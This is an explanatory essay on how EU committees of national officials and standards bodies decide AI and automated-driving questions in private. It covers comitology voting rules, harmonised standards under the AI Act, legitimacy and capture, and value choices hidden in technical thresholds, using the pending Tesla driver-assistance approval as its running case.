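# Legitimacy and capture risk when technical committees decide AI safety questions in private

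## Which committees are these, and what would make their decisions legitimate or captured?

The European Union is deciding whether to let cars steer themselves through city traffic while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The decision depends on a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV), a body of national officials that meets in private and may take up the matter on 15 December 2026.

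That date comes from *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has already provisionally approved Tesla's driver-assistance system for the Netherlands, and stresses that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take the wheel at once. Hands-off systems for motorways already have a route to approval, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, so what is new is their use on city streets and country roads. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC argues that the vote "is not on a narrow technical question", because it would in effect set the European norm for this kind of driving.

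Parliaments write much of the law on AI in general terms, and smaller bodies then decide what those terms require, usually out of public view. Critics often complain both that these bodies lack legitimacy, meaning that the public has no good reason to accept their decisions, and that industry has captured them. Either can be true without the other. A committee that answers to nobody may still write strict and sensible rules, and a committee may write what the largest company in the room wants even if it meets in public.

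### Three kinds of body

When a law leaves the European Commission, the EU's executive, to settle the details, committees of national officials supervise it in a system called comitology. Under a 2011 EU regulation, every committee consists of representatives of the member states, with the Commission in the chair. Each government picks its own representative, normally a civil servant from the ministry or agency concerned. The Commission drafts a measure and the committee votes on it. Under the examination procedure, a qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the population) can approve or block the draft. According to the European Parliament's summary, this procedure covers general measures and specific ones with a potentially important impact. Once the Commission adopts the measure, it is binding law. Under the weaker advisory procedure, the Commission must consider the committee's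 view but may depart from it.

CEN and CENELEC, the two associations that write most European technical standards, are private bodies rather than EU institutions. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, which nominate the experts who draft the standards. Many of these experts work for companies with a stake in the text. For AI, the drafting committee is JTC 21. Its most important product is the harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary but brings a legal advantage under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) gives a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, so a regulator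 who disagrees has to show why.

Advisory expert panels have the least formal power. The AI Act provides for two, and the Commission may decline the advice of either. The European Union's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) requires the Commission to select people with up-to-date expertise, independent of AI companies, to support enforcement. *Article 67* requires it to appoint an advisory forum from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, balancing commercial and non-commercial interests. These panels also overlap with other committees, since the Commission had to set up the scientific panel through a measure on which a committee of national officials votes.

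Accountability depends a good deal on who appoints a committee's members. A minister can replace an official who votes against instructions, and the Commission can decline to renew an expert's appointment, but no elected politician chooses or removes the engineers on a standards committee.

### From statute to standard

Since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009, Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) have been able to give the Commission two kinds of rule-making power. The Commission uses delegated acts to supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of a law, and either Parliament or the Council can veto them. Under the AI Act, they have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform conditions for applying a law. Member states control these acts through committees of their representatives, a system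 called comitology, and Parliament can do little more than point out that the Commission has exceeded its mandate.

Whether a measure is labelled delegated or implementing therefore decides who can stop it, and the distinction is loose. Hofmann, Coman-Kund and Xhaferri (2025), in *Assessing the Post-Lisbon European Union's System of Delegated Powers at Fifteen*, remark that it is hard to imagine implementing a norm without supplementing it. In practice Parliament and the Council bargain over the choice. Mendes (2015), in *The making of delegated and implementing acts*, cites early observations that Parliament may give up a delegated act in return for concessions on the substance of a law, which sends the matter to a committee where Parliament has very little say. She adds that nobody knew how often this happened. She also considers Parliament's veto over delegated acts weak, because Parliament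 cannot amend them, needs a majority of all its members to reject one, and is short of time, staff and information.

Standards sit below these acts. For example, the AI Act classes an AI system that sorts job applicants as high-risk and requires, among other things, an appropriate level of accuracy, but gives no figure. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and experts draft one. Once the Commission has assessed and cited it, an employer's software supplier can comply by following it. If no acceptable standard appears, the Commission can instead write "common specifications" by implementing act, which involves the national officials again.

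The importance of that last link became clear in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives other reasons too, including the slow creation of national authorities, but the European Parliament and the Council changed the dates partly because private committees had not finished the standards, which are voluntary.

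The same regulation removed one task from comitology. The Commission no longer uses implementing acts to approve codes of practice, the voluntary documents that help makers of general-purpose AI models comply. The stated reason is that these codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses them without a vote of national officials and publishes its assessment, which is somewhat more open but removes one check on the Commission.

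Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Union's *Chapter XIII* (2024) has the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules under vehicle law, in this case the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). Under Article 39 of that regulation, a manufacturer whose new technology clashes with existing rules can still apply for type approval, the official certificate that allows a vehicle or system to go on sale, if tests prove at least an equivalent level of safety. One national authority may approve the technology provisionally for its own territory. The Commission then decides for the whole EU by implementing act, under the examination procedure. If it approves, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules. Because approving one product triggers this wider change, ETSC treats a vote on one company's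 system as a vote on policy.

### What legitimacy would require

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave two grounds on which people might accept the EU's authority. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what citizens want, as expressed through elections and other forms of participation. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve citizens' problems. In a 2013 article, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process, including its transparency, accountability and openness to the people concerned. She argued that good results can make up for limited participation, but a fair process cannot make up for a bad policy, and a biased or incompetent process can discredit a good one.

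For a committee of officials, the input claim rests on national elections. Voters choose a parliament, the parliament questions a minister, and the minister instructs the official. Confidentiality weakens this chain in Brussels. According to a text on EU Monitor, the standard rules of procedure make a committee's discussions confidential and leave each state's position out of the summary records. Parliaments can still scrutinise decisions made nationally. In June 2026 the Dutch infrastructure minister had to explain the Tesla approval to the House of Representatives, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The House would learn of a position taken inside the TCMV only if the minister disclosed it or someone obtained the papers. Standards committees have no such chain, so their input claim has to rest on who takes part in drafting, and whether consumer groups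 and small firms can afford to be there.

Closed committees look weakest on throughput legitimacy. The rules of one comitology committee, published by the European Commission (2016) and based on its standard rules, let the chair or a simple majority of members convene a meeting. Outsiders have no comparable right, and in its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC complains that interested groups have no formal opportunity to be properly informed about the Tesla file, raise questions or give input. Hofmann and colleagues list elements of a sound procedure, such as access to documents, notice of coming rules, consultation and a duty of care, and observe that the comitology regulation covers only the stage after the Commission has produced a draft. By then the main choices may already have been made. Mendes goes further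 and argues that the EU treaties' provisions on democracy already limit the institutions' freedom to design procedures. She also sees serious risks in treating interest groups as a source of democratic legitimacy, and thinks they should complement elected bodies.

Defenders of technical committees usually justify them by their results, arguing that specialists get the details right. That may well be true, but when a committee votes, it can only predict those results. The claim is justified later, if crash data and fault reports support it and people outside the committee can read them.

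### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule and so organise to get it, while the cost spreads over millions of people who each lose too little to fight it. His examples included limits on the weight of trucks and licences for occupations. The theory explains why capture should be common, but it can lead people to assume too quickly that a regulator was captured because the industry gained, when companies also gain from good rules.

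Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to stop that inference in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, turns repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it therefore has three things to show:

- a public interest that one can state, and that others can dispute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
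- intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have produced the shift.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different regulator, from weak capture, where industry pressure does the public some harm but the regulation is still worth having.

The first step, defining the public interest, is unusually easy in vehicle law because Article 39 sets it as a safety level at least equivalent to the existing rules. A charge against the TCMV would now fail at the next step, showing a shift away from that standard, because the committee had not voted by early December 2026. An accuser could already apply the test to the Dutch approval, but would need evidence that the system falls short of equivalent safety, and much of that evidence is in a file that outsiders cannot see.

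People often offer evidence of access or influence in place of evidence for these steps. Access means that a company gets meetings, seats or papers. Influence means that a decision changes because of what the company said or did. Influence need not be harmful. For example, an engineer can improve a rule by telling the committee that its test would damage the sensor. Capture is influence that the company uses to pull the rule away from the public interest.

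The Tesla correspondence shows that access to regulators does not guarantee influence over them. According to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, the company gave regulators a confidential presentation in which it expected EU-wide approval in the second or third quarter of 2026. Road-safety groups did not have that kind of access. Yet in the same emails, a Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official questioned its use on icy roads. Both quarters passed without a vote, and in late November the meeting was postponed again, as reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

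Officials who have spent years among an industry's engineers may come to see risk as the engineers do, without anyone intending it. A strict reading of the Carpenter and Moss test would not count this as capture, because the third step requires intent. Intent is also the hardest thing to document when meetings are private, so a failure to prove capture is weaker evidence of its absence in a closed committee than in an open one.

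### Why the meetings are closed

The usual reasons for confidentiality are respectable, and one of them is candour. In private, officials can admit doubt, ask naive questions and give way to a better argument, whereas they defend fixed positions if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. The Swedish and Finnish emails were blunt, and their writers would probably have been less so in a public hearing.

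Another reason for privacy is to protect trade secrets. RDW explains that it cannot always disclose the substance of type approvals because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during the process. Without that protection, companies might share only the legal minimum, and the regulator would know less. Privacy also makes decisions faster. RDW alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, for whole vehicles and components, and no authority could hold a public debate on each.

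However, secrecy removes the easiest way to catch mistakes, which is to let people with other knowledge read the reasoning. It also lets a government take one position in Brussels and another at home. And it favors the applicant, who can argue from its own file while critics have to rely on leaks and document requests. The Nordic officials' doubts became public only because someone released the emails.

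Each reason for secrecy justifies less of it than the rules now provide. The need for candour is a reason to keep discussions private, but a much weaker reason to withhold a state's final position. Trade secrets justify redacting test data and source code, but hardly the criteria an authority used to judge the system safe. Speed is a strong argument for secrecy when the decision concerns a new headlamp, but a weak one when the measure obliges the Commission to start rewriting the general rules, and confidentiality has not made the Tesla decision quick. Secrecy also hurts officials, because one who resisted a manufacturer's pressure cannot prove it from a summary record that omits his country's position.

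## When does a technical measure settle a question of values?

Closed committees are easiest to defend when experts can find the answer to the question before them. Few people want a public debate on how to measure a car's braking distance. ETSC objects that the committee handling the Tesla file faces a different sort of question, and critics of AI standards raise a similar objection. Philosophers of science have explained fairly exactly how a measurement can involve a choice about values.

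### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that doing science requires value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

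Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, credits the term to Carl Hempel. A false positive is a reported danger that doesn't exist, and a false negative is a real danger that goes undetected. Institutions deliberately favor one error over the other. As Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients so that it misses very few real ones, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

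Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, with a fourth as a control, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-read the same slides and came to different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and encourages strict, perhaps needless, rules, while leaving them out encourages weak rules. The people reading the slides made this choice well before regulators saw any numbers. An industry-sponsored re-reading made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

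### The price of a false alarm

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. It gives each case a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A low threshold catches 90 of the dangerous cases and raises 500 false alarms, while a high one catches 70 and raises 100. The low threshold therefore catches 20 more dangerous cases and adds 400 false alarms, or 20 for each extra catch. Whoever chooses between the two thresholds is deciding whether catching one more dangerous case is worth 20 more false alarms.

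Engineers can measure every number in that paragraph except how many false alarms people should accept for one more correct detection. If a false alarm means that a radiologist looks at a scan again, accepting 20 of them to find one more tumour seems reasonable. If it means that the police stop an innocent person, many people would reject the same ratio without making any statistical error.

Overall accuracy, the figure most often advertised, does not help in choosing between the two thresholds because it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. That equal weighting is also a value judgment, and hardly anyone would choose it for a safety system. The low threshold gets 510 cases wrong and so is 94.9% accurate, while the high one gets 130 wrong and is 98.7% accurate. A system that never raised an alarm would get only the 100 dangerous cases wrong and be 99% accurate.

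The number of false alarms for each extra dangerous case caught also depends on where people use the system. If only 10 cases in 10,000 are dangerous, and the system's error rates stay the same, the low threshold catches two more of them but raises about 400 more false alarms, or some 200 for each. A committee that writes a single threshold into a rule for all settings therefore makes a different tradeoff in each, perhaps without noticing.

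Some improvements require no such tradeoff. A new model that caught 90 dangerous cases with only 100 false alarms would beat both old options, and nobody would need to weigh values to prefer it. Much of engineering is like this, so engineers may fairly object when critics call all of it politics.

Some philosophers reject Rudner's argument. In the classic reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) held that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. Douglas answers that someone must still judge whether the probability estimate is good enough, so the value judgment remains, at an earlier step where it is harder to see. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) disagree, arguing that science has adequate standards of its own for setting evidential thresholds.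 They also argue that social values would make its conclusions less justified, since people have no agreed way to settle disputes about those values. They would keep the question of what is true separate from the question of what to do.

That dispute matters less for committees than for laboratories, because Jeffrey's scientist can leave the decision to someone else, while a committee that approves a vehicle or sets a pass mark is deciding what to do. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele goes further, arguing that even scientists who only advise policy makers cannot, in practice, avoid value judgments.

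### Open words in the AI Act

Several phrases in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems leave value judgments open. The European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires a provider to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator may or may not check later.

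For a tool that sorts job applicants, engineers can estimate how often it rejects a qualified person and how far a design change would lower that rate. But those estimates don't determine how low the rate must be before the provider may stop reducing it. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which makes it harder for a company to change its standard after seeing the results, but the article gives no number. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have had providers reduce risks by design "as far as possible". The final text says "in as far as technically feasible", which leaves open whether a provider may stop when the next safeguard would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

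The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data sets for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". Engineers can count who is in the data and compare error rates between groups, but they cannot determine from this which kind of equality the law should aim at. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women meet the requirements. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. To select 25% of each, it would have to turn away 50 qualified men and accept 50 unqualified women. Someone could call either result unbiased. If the requirements came from past managers' ratings, "no mistakes" only means agreement with those managers.

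Discrimination law narrows the choice but does not remove it. According to *It's complicated* (2025), an article on fairness and discrimination under the Act, the Act leaves much of the detail to standards, which have limits too. If the Act requires tests for discrimination in a system's input data but not its output, a standard cannot necessarily require more. In the hiring example, the input data could be perfectly representative, and the conflict would appear only in the output.

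Even accuracy, which looks like the most technical of these requirements, raises a question of values. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and makes providers declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Engineers can establish the state of the art by testing what is on the market. But if every exam-grading system on the market misgraded one paper in ten, a new one that did the same would meet the state of the art, and testing would not settle whether pupils should have to accept that error rate.

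The EU has long used technical standards to fill gaps in product law. This causes little trouble for toys or radios because people mostly agree on what counts as an injury. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes extending this method to fundamental rights as new and difficult. Hennessy and Mügge (2026) argue in *European standardization in flux* that the method assumes a neat division between political and technical rules, and that standards defining automated discrimination or system safety do not fit that division.

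When the AI Act was still a proposal, Michael Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* identified value-laden choices in its articles that standards bodies would have to make. More recent work suggests that these bodies may decline to make such choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that European standards usually avoid hard normative questions, and expects the accuracy standards to prescribe procedures while leaving the main choices to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), standards bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that set no requirements because the bodies seem to lack democratic legitimacy.

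There is also a practical reason. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, and standards must also give concrete, verifiable specifications. The threshold example shows why it is hard to do both. A threshold that suits medical scans would strike the wrong balance between errors in police work, so a general standard will tend to require each provider to choose its own threshold and document it.

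This restraint is understandable, but it moves the choice from a committee of experts to a company with a direct interest in the answer, whose reasoning is kept in a technical file. If the company follows every step of a cited standard, it may also gain the presumption of conformity, however much weight it gave to false alarms. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 17* raises a general concern that the Act relies too much on private governance and so constrains democratic oversight. A standard made up of procedures would be a clear example.

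### What only the legislature may decide

EU law has its own test for whether a measure is technical. Parliament and the Council may leave the details of a law to others, but they must decide its "essential elements" themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) in Parliament v Council, case C-355/10, shows how the test works.

The case concerned rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. The Commission drafted them under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, which allowed "additional measures" on surveillance through a committee procedure. The committee of national officials reached no opinion, so the draft went to the Council. Parliament did not use the veto it then had, and the Council adopted the rules in April 2010. They let border guards stop, board and search ships, seize them, and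 take the people on board to a country outside the EU. They also covered where to land people rescued at sea. Parliament then sued, and the Court annulled the whole decision.

The Court started from the principle that nobody may delegate provisions that require "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature". It gave two main reasons for finding such choices here. First, writing the rules meant weighing conflicting interests, and the result could make the same act by a border guard compulsory, optional or forbidden. Second, the powers interfered so seriously with the fundamental rights of the people on board that the legislature had to be involved. Part of the document was labelled non-binding "guidelines", but the Court gave this no weight because patrols had to follow the plan that contained them.

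This comes close to Rudner's point. The Court considered whether someone had to weigh one party's interests against another's and how much depended on the result, not how complicated the rules were. The test is still loose. In a note on the judgment, the Council of the European Union (2012) restated it as a rule that essential elements are those that need political choices by the legislature, which is nearly circular. The part about rights gives a court something more definite to apply, and den Heijer and Tauschinsky, in *Where human rights meet administrative law*, treat the case as being about both political choices and rights.

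Parliament and the Council still have to choose between delegated and implementing acts for non-essential matters. In a 2014 case on biocides, the Court left that choice largely to them, and the results are hard to explain. Parliament has no veto over updates to the EU's list of permitted novel foods, which are made by implementing act, but it does have one over updates to the list of food additives, which are made under an older procedure. Hofmann and colleagues also note that the Commission now routinely consults national experts on delegated acts, so the two systems of control have begun to merge. Parliament therefore does not reliably have a veto over the most political questions.

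An essential-elements challenge to the AI Act's open words would probably fail. The Court did fault the Borders Code for describing the guards' duties only in the abstract, and "acceptable" is abstract too. But the AI Act states its requirements itself, and the standards are voluntary and give nobody a power like that of seizing a ship. The test also governs what the legislature delegates to EU institutions, chiefly the Commission, so it offers less protection the further a choice moves from public bodies. It would bear on common specifications or a vehicle approval, but it fits a private standard badly and a company's own threshold hardly at all.

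### Which choices need political scrutiny

Defenders of the present system can reply that legislators delegated on purpose. Hennessy and Mügge note that standards bodies have expertise that lawmakers lack, and that a standard is easier to update than a statute. On sensitive matters, they add, policy makers may also like having someone settle the issue away from public questioning. Expertise and ease of updating are good reasons to delegate, but a wish to avoid public questioning is a reason to look more closely at what legislators delegated. In the boats case, the Council argued that the legislature could decide for itself what was essential. The Court held instead that what is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, and that Parliament could sue even though it had not objected earlier.

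Legislators can also write detailed rules on values when they want to. The original Article 10 set conditions under which developers could use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Elected politicians made this trade-off between privacy and equality, and in 2026 they revisited it and moved the rule to a new Article 4a.

A stronger defence is that detail needs expertise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) presents standards as the way to turn abstract values into requirements and tests that an auditor can check and reproduce. Parliament would do that job badly. But while expertise covers what each threshold would lead to, an engineer's opinion on how much a wrongful rejection matters counts no more than any other citizen's. Experts also can't give politicians pure facts to weigh, as the dioxin slides show. Douglas gives another case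 from toxicology, where experts disagree about whether some carcinogens have a safe dose, and their starting assumption shapes how they read the data. Experts can, however, show the options they turned down, which scientific papers rarely do. If a committee recorded both thresholds in the example, with their numbers, any reader could work out what 20 false alarms were traded against.

The hardest objection for critics to answer is that every rule contains value choices. A headlamp standard, for example, balances the driver's view of the road against glare for oncoming traffic. If every decision involves inductive risk, critics cannot use it to pick out which ones should go to a parliament, and parliaments have too little time to take them all.

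The Court's reasoning suggests a workable test. A choice deserves political scrutiny when better data would not settle it, the options shift serious harm or the loss of rights from one group to another, and the law does not say how to weigh them. The headlamp choice mostly does not meet this test, because nearly every driver sometimes needs the light and is sometimes dazzled by it. The choice of file format for a system's logs does not meet it at all. The choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates in hiring does, and so does the choice of what share of qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject. Methods for measuring accuracy are usually technical, but a pass mark based on overall accuracy is not, because it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad.

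Vehicle approval is partly a technical question and partly a question of values. The legislature required a level of safety at least equivalent to the existing rules, and data can show whether cars with a driver-assistance system crash less often. But suppose a system saved ten people inside cars each year and killed four more pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, yet people could still reasonably disagree about whether that was equivalent safety, because the pedestrians did not buy the car. The officials' doubts about letting Tesla's system exceed the speed limit raise a similar issue, since the people in the car arrive sooner while much of the added risk falls on people outside it.

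## How does an EU committee of national officials approve a measure on AI?

When a choice between passengers' safety and pedestrians' safety reaches the Commission as a draft implementing act, national officials vote on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the voting rules for every committee of this kind, and the AI Act adopts them almost unchanged. Article 98 of the Act, which SpringLex's *Article 98 Committee procedure* reproduces from the Official Journal, gives the Commission a committee. It also applies the examination procedure in Article 5 of the 2011 regulation wherever the Act refers to that procedure.

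### From draft to vote

The Commission drafts the measure, and one of its officials chairs the committee but cannot vote. Except in justified cases, the chair must send members the text and an agenda at least 14 days before the meeting. A ministry may therefore get only two weeks' formal notice to read the draft, consult its own experts and instruct its official.

Any member may suggest amendments until the committee votes, but only the chair can present an amended version. The committee therefore cannot rewrite a measure against the Commission's wishes, as a parliament can rewrite a bill. Under the regulation, the chair must seek the widest possible support and explain to members what happened to their suggestions. Members' bargaining power comes from their votes, because a chair who is short of votes has a strong reason to accept some of their suggestions. Most of the negotiation therefore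 happens before the vote.

In justified cases, the chair can ask for votes in writing instead of holding a meeting. A member who neither opposes the draft nor explicitly abstains before the deadline is counted as agreeing to it. Any member can normally end the written procedure by asking for a meeting. The procedure saves time on routine measures, but a government can end up supporting a measure because its officials did not reply.

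### Counting the votes

A positive opinion needs a qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the population. The EU has about 450 million people, so the supporting states must represent roughly 293 million people.

A minority can prevent a qualified majority in two ways. Any 13 states can do it, because only 14 remain. A smaller group can also do it if it has at least four states and more than 35% of the EU's population, about 158 million people. The four-state minimum exists to restrain the largest countries. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's people but cannot block a draft that everyone else supports.

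Suppose the committee votes on a measure that specifies how companies must test hiring software for bias. Twenty-two governments vote in favour, France, Poland, Sweden and Austria vote against, and Germany abstains. (The positions are invented, and the populations are round figures for 2025.) A positive or negative opinion needs a qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU population. The supporters have enough states but only about 54% of the population, and the four opponents have about 28%, so the committee delivers no opinion.

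The draft would have passed if Germany had voted for it instead of abstaining, because the supporting countries would then have had about 72% of the EU's population. At this stage, an abstention hurts a draft as much as a vote against it, but abstaining lets a minister tell voters at home that the government did not oppose the measure.

The chair could also try to win over the smaller opponents by changing the text. Adding Poland alone would raise the supporters' share to about 62%, which is too little. Adding both Poland and Sweden would raise it to about 64%, still too little, but only Germany, France and Austria would remain opposed. The draft would then pass anyway, because three states cannot form a blocking minority.

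Rejecting a draft is much harder than obstructing it. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland together have about two-thirds of the EU's people. If all five voted against a draft and the other 22 states voted in favour, the committee would still deliver no opinion, because rejection requires at least 15 states.

### When the committee delivers no opinion

A positive opinion obliges the Commission to adopt the measure, and a negative one forbids it. If there is no opinion, the Commission may choose to adopt the draft, except in these cases:

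- the measure concerns taxation, financial services, certain trade safeguards, or the protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants;
- the law behind the measure forbids adoption without an opinion;
- a simple majority of the states, 14 of 27, opposes the draft.

The third exception depends on how many governments oppose a draft, whatever their population. The 14 smallest states, with only about 12% of the EU's people, can stop the Commission from adopting one straight away by voting against it. The five largest have two-thirds of the people but are too few to trigger the exception on their own.

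Some EU laws use the second exception to bar the Commission from acting without an opinion, but Article 98 of the AI Act does not. If the committee gives no opinion on a measure under the Act, the Commission may therefore adopt it unless it concerns health or safety or at least 14 states object.

The list does not mention fundamental rights, so it fits the AI Act unevenly. A specification for AI in medical devices plainly concerns human health, so the Commission could not adopt it straight after a vote that produced no opinion. The main danger in hiring software, however, is discrimination. On a narrow reading, the Commission could adopt the bias-testing measure in the example the next day, even though governments representing almost half the population had declined to support it. A lawyer could argue that the Act's requirements protect health, safety and rights together, so any general specification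 under them also concerns safety. The text allows both readings. If the narrow reading is right, the limit on the Commission is weakest for measures on discrimination, where better data is least likely to settle disagreements.

When one of the exceptions applies, the chair can either bring an amended draft back to the same committee within two months or send the draft within one month to the appeal committee, a second body of member-state representatives that the Commission also chairs. The regulation calls for an "appropriate level of representation" there, in the hope that more senior people can find a compromise that the specialists could not. The appeal committee normally meets between two and six weeks after the referral and must give its opinion within two months of the referral. The appeal route therefore takes at most about three months from the failed vote.

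The appeal committee votes by the same qualified majority. If it supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it, and if it rejects the draft, the Commission must drop it. If it also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the measure, this time with no exception for health and safety. The Commission can therefore make a safety measure binding across the EU even if it never had a qualified majority behind it.

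The regulation's preamble adds a softer restraint. In sensitive areas such as consumer health and food safety, the Commission undertakes to avoid, as far as possible, going against any "predominant position" in the appeal committee that a measure is inappropriate. This does not help much when governments are evenly split or many abstain. Such situations have arisen over genetically modified food and feed, where the European Commission reported in 2017 that every authorisation vote had ended without an opinion, both in the committee and on appeal.

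A good argument for letting the Commission make the final decision is that the law often requires an answer, for instance to a company that has applied for an authorisation, and a blocking minority could otherwise postpone that answer indefinitely. But giving the Commission the final say makes it hard for voters who dislike a measure to know whom to hold to account, because governments that abstained can blame the Commission, and the Commission can reply that the governments had two chances to stop it.

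The 2011 regulation also has an emergency route that lets the Commission adopt a measure first and consult the committee within 14 days. The measure normally lasts up to six months, but under the examination procedure a negative opinion from the committee ends it immediately. The Commission can use this route only if the underlying law provides for it, and Article 98 of the AI Act does not.

### What Parliament can do

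Article 11 of the regulation allows the European Parliament or the Council to tell the Commission at any time that a draft implementing act exceeds the powers the law gave it. The Commission must then review the draft and tell them whether it will maintain, amend or withdraw it, but the objection is not binding.

Article 11 is narrow as well as weak. It lets Parliament object that the Commission has gone beyond its mandate, but not that a measure within the mandate is bad policy. If a specification let hiring tools wrongly reject a large share of qualified women, members could object under Article 11 only by showing that the AI Act did not allow the Commission to write such a rule. They could still pass a critical resolution, as they can on any subject.

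Parliament also has little time to object before the committee votes. It receives the agenda and the draft from the Commission when the committee's members do, which may be only two weeks before the vote. Parliament holds full sessions about once a month, so a formal objection can easily come after the vote. If it still arrives before the Commission adopts the act, the Commission must consider it.

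Parliament has much more power over delegated acts. It can veto them, and it can revoke the Commission's power to make them at any time. The AI Act grants most of these powers for five years, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission expects to need the power again, it has a reason to listen to Parliament even when a veto is unlikely.

But implementing acts are far more common. The European Commission counted 1,494 of them in 2016, against 137 delegated acts, so the veto applied to roughly one in twelve of these measures. Many implementing acts are too routine to be worth debating in Parliament.

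Members of Parliament also rely on informal contact. The European Parliament has a working group that follows how the Commission implements the AI Act, and at one meeting the drafters of a code on labelling AI-generated content reported on their progress and took questions. This gives members information while they can still influence a text, but only the drafters and those who attended can know whether it changed anything. After adoption, Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul a measure, as it did over the sea patrols. The Court reviews whether the measure was lawful, not its merits.

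### What the public can see

The Commission keeps a register of committee proceedings, known as the comitology register. It must contain agendas, draft measures, voting results, the final text and summary records of meetings, with lists of the ministries and agencies that members came from. However, the regulation requires the Commission to publish only the references to these documents and some statistics. The Commission can publish the documents themselves, and people can request them under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which contain exceptions for commercial interests and for decisions still in progress.

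The regulation also gives each member the right to have its position recorded in the minutes. The minutes go to the committee's members, but the register is not required to include them. It holds summary records instead, which leave out each state's position, so the public does not automatically see a government's recorded dissent.

When ministers vote on a law, the Council of the EU issues a public note showing how each state voted. *Voting result* (2026), for example, gives the outcome of the vote on the Digital Omnibus, the July amendments to the AI Act, and is dated 29 June, the day of the vote. A Dutch or Swedish citizen can therefore look up how her government voted on postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, but not how it voted on the measures that implement the Act. Several reform proposals would close this gap.

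The preambles of both AI Act regulations that the committee has approved state that the measures "are in accordance with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee". This implies that the committee gave a positive opinion, so at least 15 states supported each regulation, though some may have done so by staying silent. The statement does not show whether the vote was unanimous or whether the chair changed the text to win the last few votes.

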